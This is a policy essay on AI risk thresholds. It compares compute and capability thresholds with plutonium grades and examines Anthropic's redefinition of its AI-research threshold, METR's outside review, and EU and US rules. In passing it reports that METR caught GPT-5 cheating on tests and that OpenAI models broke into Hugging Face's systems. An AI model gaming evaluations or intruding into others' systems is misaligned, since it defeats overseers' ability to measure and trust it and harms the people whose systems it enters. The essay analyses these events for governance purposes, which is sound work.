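Anthropic could also add the protections and still release the model, so it did not have to choose between caution and its business. A similar decision would be much harder if stopping were the only available protection.

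By February 2026 Anthropic had the same trouble with its threshold for AI research. It determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although its policy required such a report only for models above the threshold.

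### A threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic worries about AI that speeds up AI research because such AI could bring all the other dangers sooner. Under its policy, the research threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the company comes to "observe or expect" that AI capabilities are improving at double the earlier rate, provided that automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

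Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, developers use three times as much computation each year and their methods become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold improvement. Two such years give an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). If computation still grew only threefold that year, methods would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three years' improvement at the old rate (3 × 3 × 3).

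The researchers themselves would have to speed up by more than that, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Research needs computation for experiments as well as people's work. In her simple model the two are equally important, so if the computation stays the same, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of the work done:

pace of discovery ∝ √(researchers' work × computation for experiments)

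Tripling the pace would then take nine times as much work. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, but raises her guess to about ten because researchers would use up the easier ideas sooner. She considers this very uncertain, though Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

Anthropic would have crossed its threshold much earlier if it had set it at doubling researchers' productivity rather than overall progress. The February 2026 wording could mean either, and in April the company clarified that it meant overall progress.

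Anthropic revised the definition again in July. Under the new wording, the threshold is not met if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, so that overall progress stays constant. Anthropic explained that the threshold is supposed to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement by AI, and "has proven difficult to operationalize". It published a reasonable explanation for each revision, but a company that can redefine its threshold while approaching it has a kind of control that no reactor owner had. The July wording took effect only a week before the company assessed its models for the August risk report.

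### METR's assessment

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, investigated the acceleration from inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff, equivalent to about two and a half people working full time, were there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test results, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

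METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which are easier to test than open-ended work. METR said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent improvement, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' are.

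METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, but was very unsure about this too. It also found no bottleneck that would prevent progress from accelerating further, according to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) This finding matters because Anthropic's definition depends on whether the trend is likely to lead to greater acceleration, as well as on whether progress has already doubled.

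Cotra thinks Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted version. The central estimate supports her view, but the evidence is too imprecise to show whether she is right. Anthropic's definition also requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, which could be a harder standard than twice the average rate over METR's comparison period.

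Outsiders cannot resolve this from the published evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

This reason is plausible, because a detailed account of how a company doubled its pace would help competitors do the same, which could increase the danger. But the information is also commercially valuable, and an outsider cannot tell how much each concern influenced the redactions. Readers are in a similar position to those who learned that the 1962 plutonium test had succeeded but not the plutonium's isotopic composition. In this case, however, an independent organisation saw the evidence and was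 free to say which of its findings depended on the redacted parts.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's August statements about acceleration. In the public report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ..." (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under two and considered that more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97.

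METR thought the public version understated the acceleration and that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The criticism is fair, because 1.97 is only 1.5 percent below Anthropic's threshold and nobody can measure the pace of AI research nearly that precisely. Nvidia's H20 chip was 1.3 percent below an export threshold, but that margin was meaningful because its makers knew the chip's score exactly.

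METR and Anthropic disagreed less about the danger itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. It thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by then, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

### A threshold met by expectation

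On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its planned public share sale that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the filing changed. In the first version, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November the company added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, in the system card (a published safety assessment) for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it reported that the model had not met the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Both documents can be right, because the card covers one model and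 the filing covers the direction of the company's research.

It makes sense for a developer to consider expected capabilities as well as test scores. Scores improve only after researchers have done the work that improves them, so a developer that waits for the scores will act late. Similarly, inspectors watch for unexpected reactor shutdowns so that they can investigate before anyone has separated the plutonium.

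But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a test result. The filing does not specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when. METR also could not discuss some of the material, including forecasts for future models. A company that wanted to stay below such a threshold could lower its forecast, and Anthropic could have waited for clearer observations without obviously breaking its policy.

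Anthropic may have been more frank because it made the declaration in a filing where misleading investors risks legal liability. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Investors might welcome the news that a company's research is accelerating, so the declaration is weaker evidence of self-restraint than it would be if Anthropic had lost a sale by making it.

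The declaration did not require Anthropic to pause development. At this threshold, the company plans to record all critical activity in its AI development and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by models and staff. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic checks of its models' behaviour and more effective attacks on its own safeguards. These measures could be valuable, but Anthropic can take them without slowing down. A company has less reason to avoid a threshold when crossing it has minor consequences, as with the warehouse and its fire rules. The same declaration would have been much harder to make under a policy that demanded a pause.

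### Cost, visibility and warning time

A developer can lower a model's capability score by running a shorter test, which also saves staff time and computation. Rewriting a threshold is harder. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the scaling policy, have to propose the change, and the board has to approve it. The company also publishes each version of the policy with a list of changes. Outsiders can compare versions, but they usually cannot watch a test or see how much effort went into it.

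How much outsiders can learn depends heavily on the company's cooperation. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report based its case about automated research partly on internal tests and a survey of its own staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) judged in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It thought the survey provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. METR also said the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

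Publishing such criticism also required Anthropic's cooperation. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, a separate review of the August report, that the company had the right to veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. Reviewers who know of a veto may still soften their criticism, though METR's other reviews show little sign of this.

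Outside testers also rely on what the developer tells them. When METR examined OpenAI's GPT-5 before its 2025 release, it asked the company to complete a checklist. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that its measurements of the model's abilities were not misleading. METR judged that GPT-5 was probably not deliberately underperforming, although it caught the model cheating many times.

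Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review when a model has crossed the research threshold and the public report leaves out so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and they see a version with almost nothing removed. But the company's leaders, its board or the trust that helps oversee it decides whether the omissions are serious enough to require a review. At least 200 employees also see the complete report and could object.

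The warning time may be short. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and at twice the old pace, six months would bring as much progress as a year used to. METR's review of the company's position as of 15 July came out on 5 November, almost four months later. Anthropic also promises a separate analysis within 30 days if it decides that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, but the 30 days start only when the company makes that decision.

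Better tests may not solve this for long. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. If tests become less informative while models improve faster, a developer will have to rely more on its own judgement, and outsiders will have less time to question it.

### Why developers test in-house

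Developers have good reasons to do much of the testing themselves. They have the model before anyone else, including versions without the usual safeguards, and their engineers know how to get the best performance from it. They can test repeatedly during training and make changes if the results are worrying. An outside tester who received only the finished product would learn about any problem later.

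Secrecy can protect the public as well as the company. A detailed account of a model's success at a biological task could help someone misuse the model, and sending unreleased models to many testers would create more opportunities for theft. Anthropic lists public safety, trade secrets, privacy and legal duties among its reasons for redacting reports.

These are stronger reasons for letting the developer run the tests than for letting it alone decide what the results mean. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic show that outsiders can work inside a company and examine confidential data without publishing it. But Anthropic chose to let them in and controlled which evidence they could publish. Legal requirements for audits are only beginning to take effect. Anthropic says that there are no well-established organisations or procedures for reviewing reports like its own, and that it is treating outside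 review as an experiment.

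## How far the plutonium comparison applies to AI

Only evidence about AI can establish the fourth premise of the argument from plutonium, that some AI thresholds share one or both of the grade's weaknesses. A short stage of reasoning training can transform a model, Nvidia designed chips to fit just under export limits, and Anthropic redefined its research threshold while approaching it. These facts would be just as troubling without the plutonium case. The comparison shows only that people can measure something precisely for decades and still be wrong about what the measurement means.

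A difference between plutonium and AI therefore matters here only if it changes the answer to one of the five questions about validity, operator control, cost, visibility and warning time. For example, AI chips are harder for outsiders to find because they are not radioactive, but this doesn't affect whether 10^25 FLOP is the right threshold.

### How researchers use the nuclear analogy

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) writes that the nuclear comparison has prevailed over dozens of others in debates about AI. Most researchers who use it in detail compare computing power with uranium. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends that governments treat advanced chips as they treat enriched uranium. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likens training a model to enriching uranium, because both need an input that is hard to produce and that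 governments might be able to regulate.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) draws the same parallel, and says in a footnote that "similar considerations apply" to plutonium. But the thresholds for uranium and plutonium are quite different. Officials assume that uranium below 20 percent enrichment would have to be enriched further before it could be used in a weapon, while reactor-grade plutonium can be used without further purification. Someone who compares AI to uranium will expect a model below a threshold to be some distance from dangerous, but the comparison with plutonium gives no reason to expect that.

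*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early control of a powerful technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Many list the same differences between AI and nuclear technology: AI is software, it changes faster, private companies lead its development, and there is no agreement about its dangers like the one about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

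Hatz argues that the analogy can be useful despite these differences. People can use it to borrow concepts such as deterrence, to learn from approaches that failed, and to discuss ambitious proposals more easily, because governments once took equally ambitious ones seriously. None of these uses requires AI to resemble nuclear technology closely. Her review mentions the Acheson–Lilienthal report for its plan of international control, but the report's hopes for denatured plutonium would be at least as useful to cite, as a warning.

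Her defence is convincing for warnings, which only need to identify a way that things can go wrong. But her selection of works favours it. She left out any that discussed the analogy without engaging enough with a nuclear case, so most of the 43 probably came from people who already thought nuclear history had something to teach. Choosing plutonium grades as the example is similarly biased. They show how a threshold can fail, but not how often thresholds do, and the limit on lead in children's products would give a much better impression of thresholds.

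### Filters and certificates of safety

People offered the plutonium grade as reassurance, while most supporters of compute thresholds offer them only as a filter. *Training Compute Thresholds* says compute thresholds generally should not decide which protections a model needs, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also limits compute to filtering. Using a threshold to certify safety requires the much stronger claim that anything on the safe side of it needs no closer study.

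Suppose developers release 1,000 models, of which 20 are dangerous, and 50 models exceed a compute threshold, including 15 of the dangerous ones. The threshold is a good filter, because regulators can find three quarters of the dangerous models by testing one model in twenty. But regulators could not reliably use it to certify the other 950 models as safe, because five of them are dangerous.

The distinction is a good answer to the claim that the plutonium case discredits every compute threshold. But a threshold's practical effect depends on what happens to the things it lets through, as well as on what it was intended to do.

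| Threshold | What happens on the less restricted side | Role in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium grade | Some officials treated impure plutonium as unsuitable for weapons | Certificate |
| EU compute threshold | Basic duties still apply, and the Commission can designate a model anyway | Filter |
| California's compute threshold | The law's duties for frontier models do not apply | Filter, with no second look at models it misses |
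| 2023 chip export limits | Companies could export to China without a licence or advance notice | Close to a certificate |
| Company capability thresholds | The developer can use weaker protections | Certificate |

A compute figure is a poor basis for deciding which protections a model needs. Capability thresholds base that decision on a test instead, but the developer often designs, runs and interprets the test.

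### Samples and records

A laboratory can grade plutonium from a sample years after it left the reactor, but nobody can determine training compute from a finished model alone. The model's file shows how many parameters it has, but not how many tokens the developer trained it on. By the usual estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP on 2 trillion tokens and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP on 20 trillion. The two files would be the same size, though only the second model is above the EU's threshold. To work out the training compute, an outsider would need records from the developer or from whoever supplied the computing power.

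A developer could also scatter those records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives the example of BLOOM, an open language model whose training took 5.8 × 10^23 operations. In theory, its developers could have disguised the work as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 operations each. If they had spread these jobs among several cloud companies, each company would have seen only a modest customer, and the companies would have had to share information to detect the full training run.

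The problem is worse between rival governments. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* lists the difficulty of observing thresholds among the first limits of the nuclear analogy. Even honest records help little until both sides agree on what to count. Panda (2026) calls definitions "really annoying (and critical)" in *Trust, but P(verify)*, a set of lessons for AI from nuclear verification.

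All of this makes a compute threshold less trustworthy than a plutonium grade. It is therefore an odd reason to set aside the lesson of plutonium, whose grade failed as a safety barrier even though laboratories could measure it accurately. Other AI thresholds are easier to check, because a laboratory can measure a chip's performance and anyone with a copy of a model can test it.

### Fixed isotopes and changing methods

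The comparison with plutonium could make a compute threshold look more durable than it is. Plutonium isotopes have fixed properties, but better methods keep changing what a given amount of training compute can do.

In 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds* predicted that the relationship between compute and risk would change gradually. It recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much. It also cited estimates that improvements after pre-training could have the same effect as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. If so, a model pre-trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold, could perform like one trained with 4.5 × 10^25 to 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. The upper figure also exceeds California's threshold.

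Physics fixed the composition of plutonium, but weapon designers could still find new ways to use it. The consultants who hoped to denature plutonium in 1946 warned that new kinds of weapon might one day make the denatured material usable. AI differs mostly in how quickly such changes can happen. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that a measure of AI that works now may work less well within a year.

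Plutonium is therefore a poor guide to how often legislators should revise an AI threshold. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests a more useful precedent, the US programme that controls dangerous pathogens and toxins. The law requires officials to review the programme's list at least every two years. The paper recommends reviewing compute rules at least once a year.

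### Scarce metal and copied files

Stealing plutonium from a store leaves a shortfall in its accounts, but copying a model's weights, the parameters produced by training, leaves the original in place. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that the largest models take up terabytes, which may make copying somewhat easier to notice. A developer can also publish the weights deliberately. Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that very little can then stop the weights from spreading, and that users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards with further training.

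*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* explains that published model weights let someone with moderate expertise skip the expensive training. Nuclear knowledge has never spread in quite this way. A government that obtains a weapon design still needs the material and the skill to build the weapon, and has often failed.

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) make a broader case against the comparison. They argue that AI has uses throughout the economy and no essential input that governments can withhold as they can plutonium. They also argue that AI's strategic value increases gradually, whereas a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not. Chips are the nearest equivalent to plutonium, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of them into China, and the companies that now dominate chip production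 may lose their lead. Horowitz and Kahn prefer standards and bodies like those that regulate aviation and medicines.

Supporters of chip controls reply that the supply of chips is unusually concentrated. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* notes that each type of dual-use equipment controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. This concentration is a good reason to think controls can work for now, but other companies may catch up, or developers may come to need fewer of the best chips.

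Horowitz and Kahn's argument is strong against trying to contain AI models as inspectors contain plutonium, but much weaker against learning from the plutonium grades. A threshold can be set at the wrong level whether or not governments can control the technology. Their point that AI's value increases gradually even supports the comparison, because if danger also increases gradually, any single threshold will separate models that hardly differ.

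A mistake is harder to correct with AI because models can be copied. A government that wrongly assumed its plutonium was too impure for weapons could lock the material away when it learned otherwise, but it could not recall a model that thousands of people had downloaded.

### Known and uncertain hazards

Official assessments found reactor-grade plutonium usable in weapons, though some engineers still dispute how usable it is. No equivalent finding exists for a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which may be harmless. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) reports that researchers disagree about compute thresholds in general. Some support them if legislators design them well, some reject them as poor proxies for risk, and others would use them only alongside more direct measures of the hazard.

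One reason for the disagreement is that compute is several steps away from harm. *Training Compute Thresholds* explains that more compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean greater abilities, and greater abilities tend to mean greater risk. If each of the three links had a correlation of 0.9, and each quantity depended only on the one before, the correlation between compute and risk would be about 0.73 (0.9^3). If each link had a correlation of 0.7, it would be about 0.34.

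Measuring abilities directly still leaves uncertainty. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic finds it hard to be confident whether a model passes even the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The upper threshold concerns help with new kinds of weapon. Anthropic said that if it took the wording at face value, "many models already" gave significant help.

This objection weakens the comparison most. Officials could say that the line between plutonium grades was in the wrong place for a safety barrier, but critics of a compute threshold can often say only that nobody has shown it to be in the right place. An unproven threshold may be good enough as a filter, but it can't certify that a model is safe, because uncertainty about a model's danger is not evidence of its safety.

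For some harms, there is better evidence that AI below a threshold can be dangerous. *Small models, big threats* (2026) found that people can carry out several kinds of harmful campaign using small models while staying within existing limits on computing power. A single academic biomedical experiment uses enough computation to produce hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content, so a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop a great deal of ordinary research and business.

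Once the IAEA decided not to rely on grade, it could treat almost all plutonium alike, because few organisations have any and none of them can reasonably expect to avoid supervision. This would be harder for AI regulators, because treating all AI computing alike would mean supervising universities, hospitals and online shops.

### Where the nuclear lines came from

Some critics of the analogy separate peaceful and military nuclear technology too sharply. Klyman and Piliero write of "hard lines between peaceful and military use" of nuclear technology, and contrast this with AI, where a system that helps chemists find new medicines might also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. But plutonium from a power station can fuel a reactor or go into a weapon, so it is much more like their description of AI than their description of nuclear technology. They also say that reprocessing spent fuel has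 no peaceful purpose, though France reuses some of the material it recovers, and South Korea wants reprocessing to manage its waste.

In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich, a University of Vienna historian who has written a history of the IAEA, argues that the lines in nuclear technology came out of political, legal and technical negotiations, because the technology did not come with clear ones. She argues that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons centered on disagreements about where those lines lay. Governments adopted the controls they were willing to accept, which were not always the most foolproof. The argument over whether 20 percent is too high for uranium fuel shows that such disagreements can continue long after officials have settled on a number.

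Governments could negotiate how much risk to accept and which activities to restrict, but not whether impure plutonium would explode. Legislators are in much the same position when they bargain over an AI threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. The number they agree on may be right, but the bargaining is a reason to check afterwards whether it marks a real difference in danger or was only the number everybody could accept.

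International agreement can also be slow. Governments took more than a decade after the Second World War to create the IAEA. LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is the harder and more urgent task, as it was with nuclear weapons. Most current AI thresholds are in national laws and company policies.

### Which lessons carry over

Any AI threshold, even one that serves only as a filter, needs separate checks for validity and operator control. It also requires asking what an operator could do next, because a model's past training compute is a poor guide to how much its developer could add next month, just as a sample of used fuel is a poor guide to a reactor's next load.

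Other lessons apply only where people treat a threshold as proof of safety. One successful explosion with impure plutonium refutes the claim that impurity makes plutonium harmless. One dangerous model below 10^25 FLOP would not refute the EU's rule in the same way, because the rule is a filter, and a filter can miss some cases and still be useful. To judge the rule, regulators would need to know how many dangerous models it misses and how much harm those models could do. The stricter standard, under which one counterexample is enough, is fair for a capability test that lets a developer use weaker protections, and for a compute figure whenever a company or an official cites a low total as proof that a model is safe.

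The IAEA's remedy of counting almost all plutonium alike does not carry over to AI, and neither does its method of accounting for material, at least for model weights that anyone can copy. Commercial pressure also worked against producing weapons-grade plutonium, because early refuelling costs a reactor owner money, whereas in AI the search for cheaper training pushes capable models below a fixed compute threshold, where they are unregulated.

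## Rules that do not rest on one number set by the operator

Legislators can't treat all AI models alike, as the IAEA does with almost all plutonium, but they can avoid basing everything on a single number. They can let officials regulate models below the threshold, regulate the company, combine several measures, revise the number, or have someone other than the operator do the measuring. Each of these designs relies on its own proxy, and operators can influence some of these proxies too.

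### When a training threshold works

A compute threshold needs no such help if two conditions hold. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, sets them out:

1. Developers need large, monitored clusters of chips to train advanced models.
2. The models that developers can train below the threshold are not dangerous.

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has in mind an international ban on training above the threshold. Such a ban would fail if even one dangerous model fell below the threshold, whereas a filter can miss a few and still be useful.

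Developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, each of which may be too small to monitor. Such training would undermine the first condition. More efficient training undermines both conditions. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The compute needed to train a dangerous model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would fall below the EU's figure of 10^25 in about two years at the slowest rate and about seven months at the fastest.

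Governments could respond by monitoring smaller clusters and restricting research that makes general AI more capable. Barnett thinks some research restrictions would be necessary to restrain AI for more than a few months. These are burdensome measures for keeping a compute threshold meaningful, and a government unwilling to adopt them needs other rules besides the threshold.

### Broad coverage with narrow exemptions

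The EU's AI Act is the closest match to the IAEA's treatment of plutonium. Every developer of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP have heavier duties. They can avoid these only by showing that their model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, and the Commission must reject the argument if the evidence is insufficient. Similarly, a government that wants its plutonium exempted from safeguards must request the exemption.

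The lower tier is much weaker than IAEA safeguards, because a copyright policy does not show whether a model could help someone make a weapon. To match the IAEA's coverage, the EU would have to demand safety tests of every general-purpose model, which could be a serious expense for a university or a start-up. The lower tier also uses a training-compute figure. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat 10^23 FLOP as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose, and a developer would struggle to build anything very capable with less.

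### Designating a model below the compute line

The EU can also apply the heavier duties to a model below 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Commission can designate any general-purpose model whose capabilities or impact it finds equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

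Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces the criteria, including the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the compute or cost of training, and the kinds of input and output. The European Commission adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. A company that distilled a powerful model into one trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore still face the heavier duties. The developer also controls most of these features, but the European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for an overall assessment, so the developer could not avoid those duties by adjusting just one feature.

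As of early December 2026, the Commission appears not to have designated any model below the compute threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported in February that an internal document listed the designation criteria among the de-prioritised rules. The Act requires a public list of systemic-risk models, so outsiders should eventually be able to see whether the Commission designates any models below the threshold.

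Officials can designate only models they know about, and a developer whose model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP has little reason to report it. In principle, the developer must notify the Commission if the model has "high impact capabilities", whatever the compute, but without settled benchmarks it could honestly conclude that the model has none. Designation will probably work better for well-known models than for obscure ones. It is also hard on small companies, which can't easily predict whether officials will designate their models. After a designation, a developer must wait six months before requesting a reassessment, and must give new reasons.

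### Models that never leave the company

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. OpenAI later reported that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role (Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*). Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers internal-only models.

The text supports both sides. Its duties apply to developers that place a model on the EU market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. The preamble also exempts a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.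 Andrš concludes that companies cannot assume a model is out of scope just because it stays in-house. A company that used an internal model to build the products it sells would find it hard to argue that the model is not essential to them.

If the duties began only at release, the developer would choose when they began, much as a reactor owner chooses when to refuel. By release, it might be too late to contain a dangerous model. Barnett points out that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, and that training leaves many copies, which nobody can verifiably delete. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, Illinois requires large developers to cover the risks of internal use in their published safety frameworks and to send the state periodic summaries.

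### Regulating the company

A regulator could decide which companies to cover instead of which models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) offers sample wording for a law that would apply to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

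Supporters of regulating AI developers rather than individual models compare the developers to banks. American regulators approve medicines one at a time because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank. AI developers also keep changing their products, and some risks come from outside any single model. A foreign government might steal a secret training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's security systems. Two models might be dangerous only in combination, if one is a skilled autonomous agent and the other contains the knowledge needed to make biological weapons.

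Rules that apply to whole companies, such as those based on spending, would also cover small, capable models, because they don't depend on the size of each model. OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many larger models at coding and mathematics in 2024. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it would almost certainly not have been covered by SB 1047, a California bill that set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and was vetoed by the governor that year.

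The EU already mixes the two approaches, because a single model above the compute line can trigger rules about how its developer is run. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains one commitment in the code of practice, which developers can use to show compliance. The commitment requires them to decide who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that it is done properly, and to give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

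Companies can arrange their spending to stay under a threshold, just as they can arrange their compute. A company could move its AI research into a separate firm, describe some of it as product development, or delay a large purchase until January. A rule that counts what a company "plans to spend" also relies on the company's own forecast. Illinois blocks the simplest kind of splitting by adding the revenue of a developer's affiliates to its own, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Financial records have an advantage over compute records because investors and tax authorities also rely on them.

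A spending threshold relies on the assumption that dangerous AI is expensive to build. Ball and Ramakrishnan were writing about frontier systems that five to ten American firms built for hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. If the cost of developing a dangerous ability keeps falling, a much smaller company could develop it while regulators are watching the richest ones.

### Combining measures without crushing small developers

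Legislators can combine limits on compute and money, but which developers a rule covers depends heavily on whether it joins the limits with "and" or "or". The table applies four possible rules to four invented developers. The compute limit is 10^26 FLOP, the revenue limit is $500 million and the research limit is $1 billion.

| Developer | Compute alone | Compute and revenue | Research spending alone | Compute or research spending |
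|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established company: 10^27 FLOP, $20 billion revenue, $10 billion research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Well-funded start-up: 2 × 10^26 FLOP, $50 million revenue, $600 million research | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Large company with a model distilled from a competitor's: 5 × 10^24 FLOP, $5 billion revenue, $3 billion research | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Small firm that retrains an open-weight model: 10^23 FLOP, $1 million revenue, $5 million research | No | No | No | No |

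California, New York and Illinois apply their heaviest duties only to developers that meet both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. This exempts the start-up, even though its model took twenty times the EU's compute threshold to train. The revenue condition is usually meant to protect small businesses, but a compute threshold already does much of that. Training one of the largest models costs at least tens of millions of dollars, so a threshold at that level excludes smaller developers, as CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* notes. Adding a revenue condition mostly helps companies that have raised a lot of money but not yet sold much.

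Those companies can afford safety work. If compliance cost $2 million a year, it would take about 0.3 percent of the start-up's research budget but 40 percent of the small firm's. Research spending is therefore a better guide than revenue to whether a company can afford to comply. The case for sparing the small firm is much stronger, and regulators also have limited staff to supervise thousands of such firms.

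But none of the four rules covers the small firm, however dangerous its model is. A government could partly close that gap by testing widely used small models at public expense and designating the few that worry it. The small firm would then have no paperwork unless officials found a problem.

### Revising the figure

*Article 51* requires the Commission to amend the EU's thresholds "when necessary" to reflect better algorithms and more efficient hardware. It sets no date for doing so, and the figure in the text was still 10^25 as of 27 July 2026. A failed Illinois bill, *SB3312*, would have gone a little further by directing a state department to review the law's definitions and recommend updates, but it stalled in the state senate in May 2026. A fixed review date at least makes officials explain why they are leaving a threshold unchanged.

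An annual review may still be too slow. At the rates Barnett cites, a threshold that was right in January would be between 3 and 60 times too high a year later. A law could lower the threshold automatically every year, but that range is far too wide to determine how much to lower it.

American agencies also have less freedom to revise a definition than they once did. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* discusses the end of Chevron deference and the rise of the major questions doctrine. Under Chevron, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The major questions doctrine requires an agency to have clear authority from Congress for major decisions. Congress would have to explicitly grant an agency the power to change the number.

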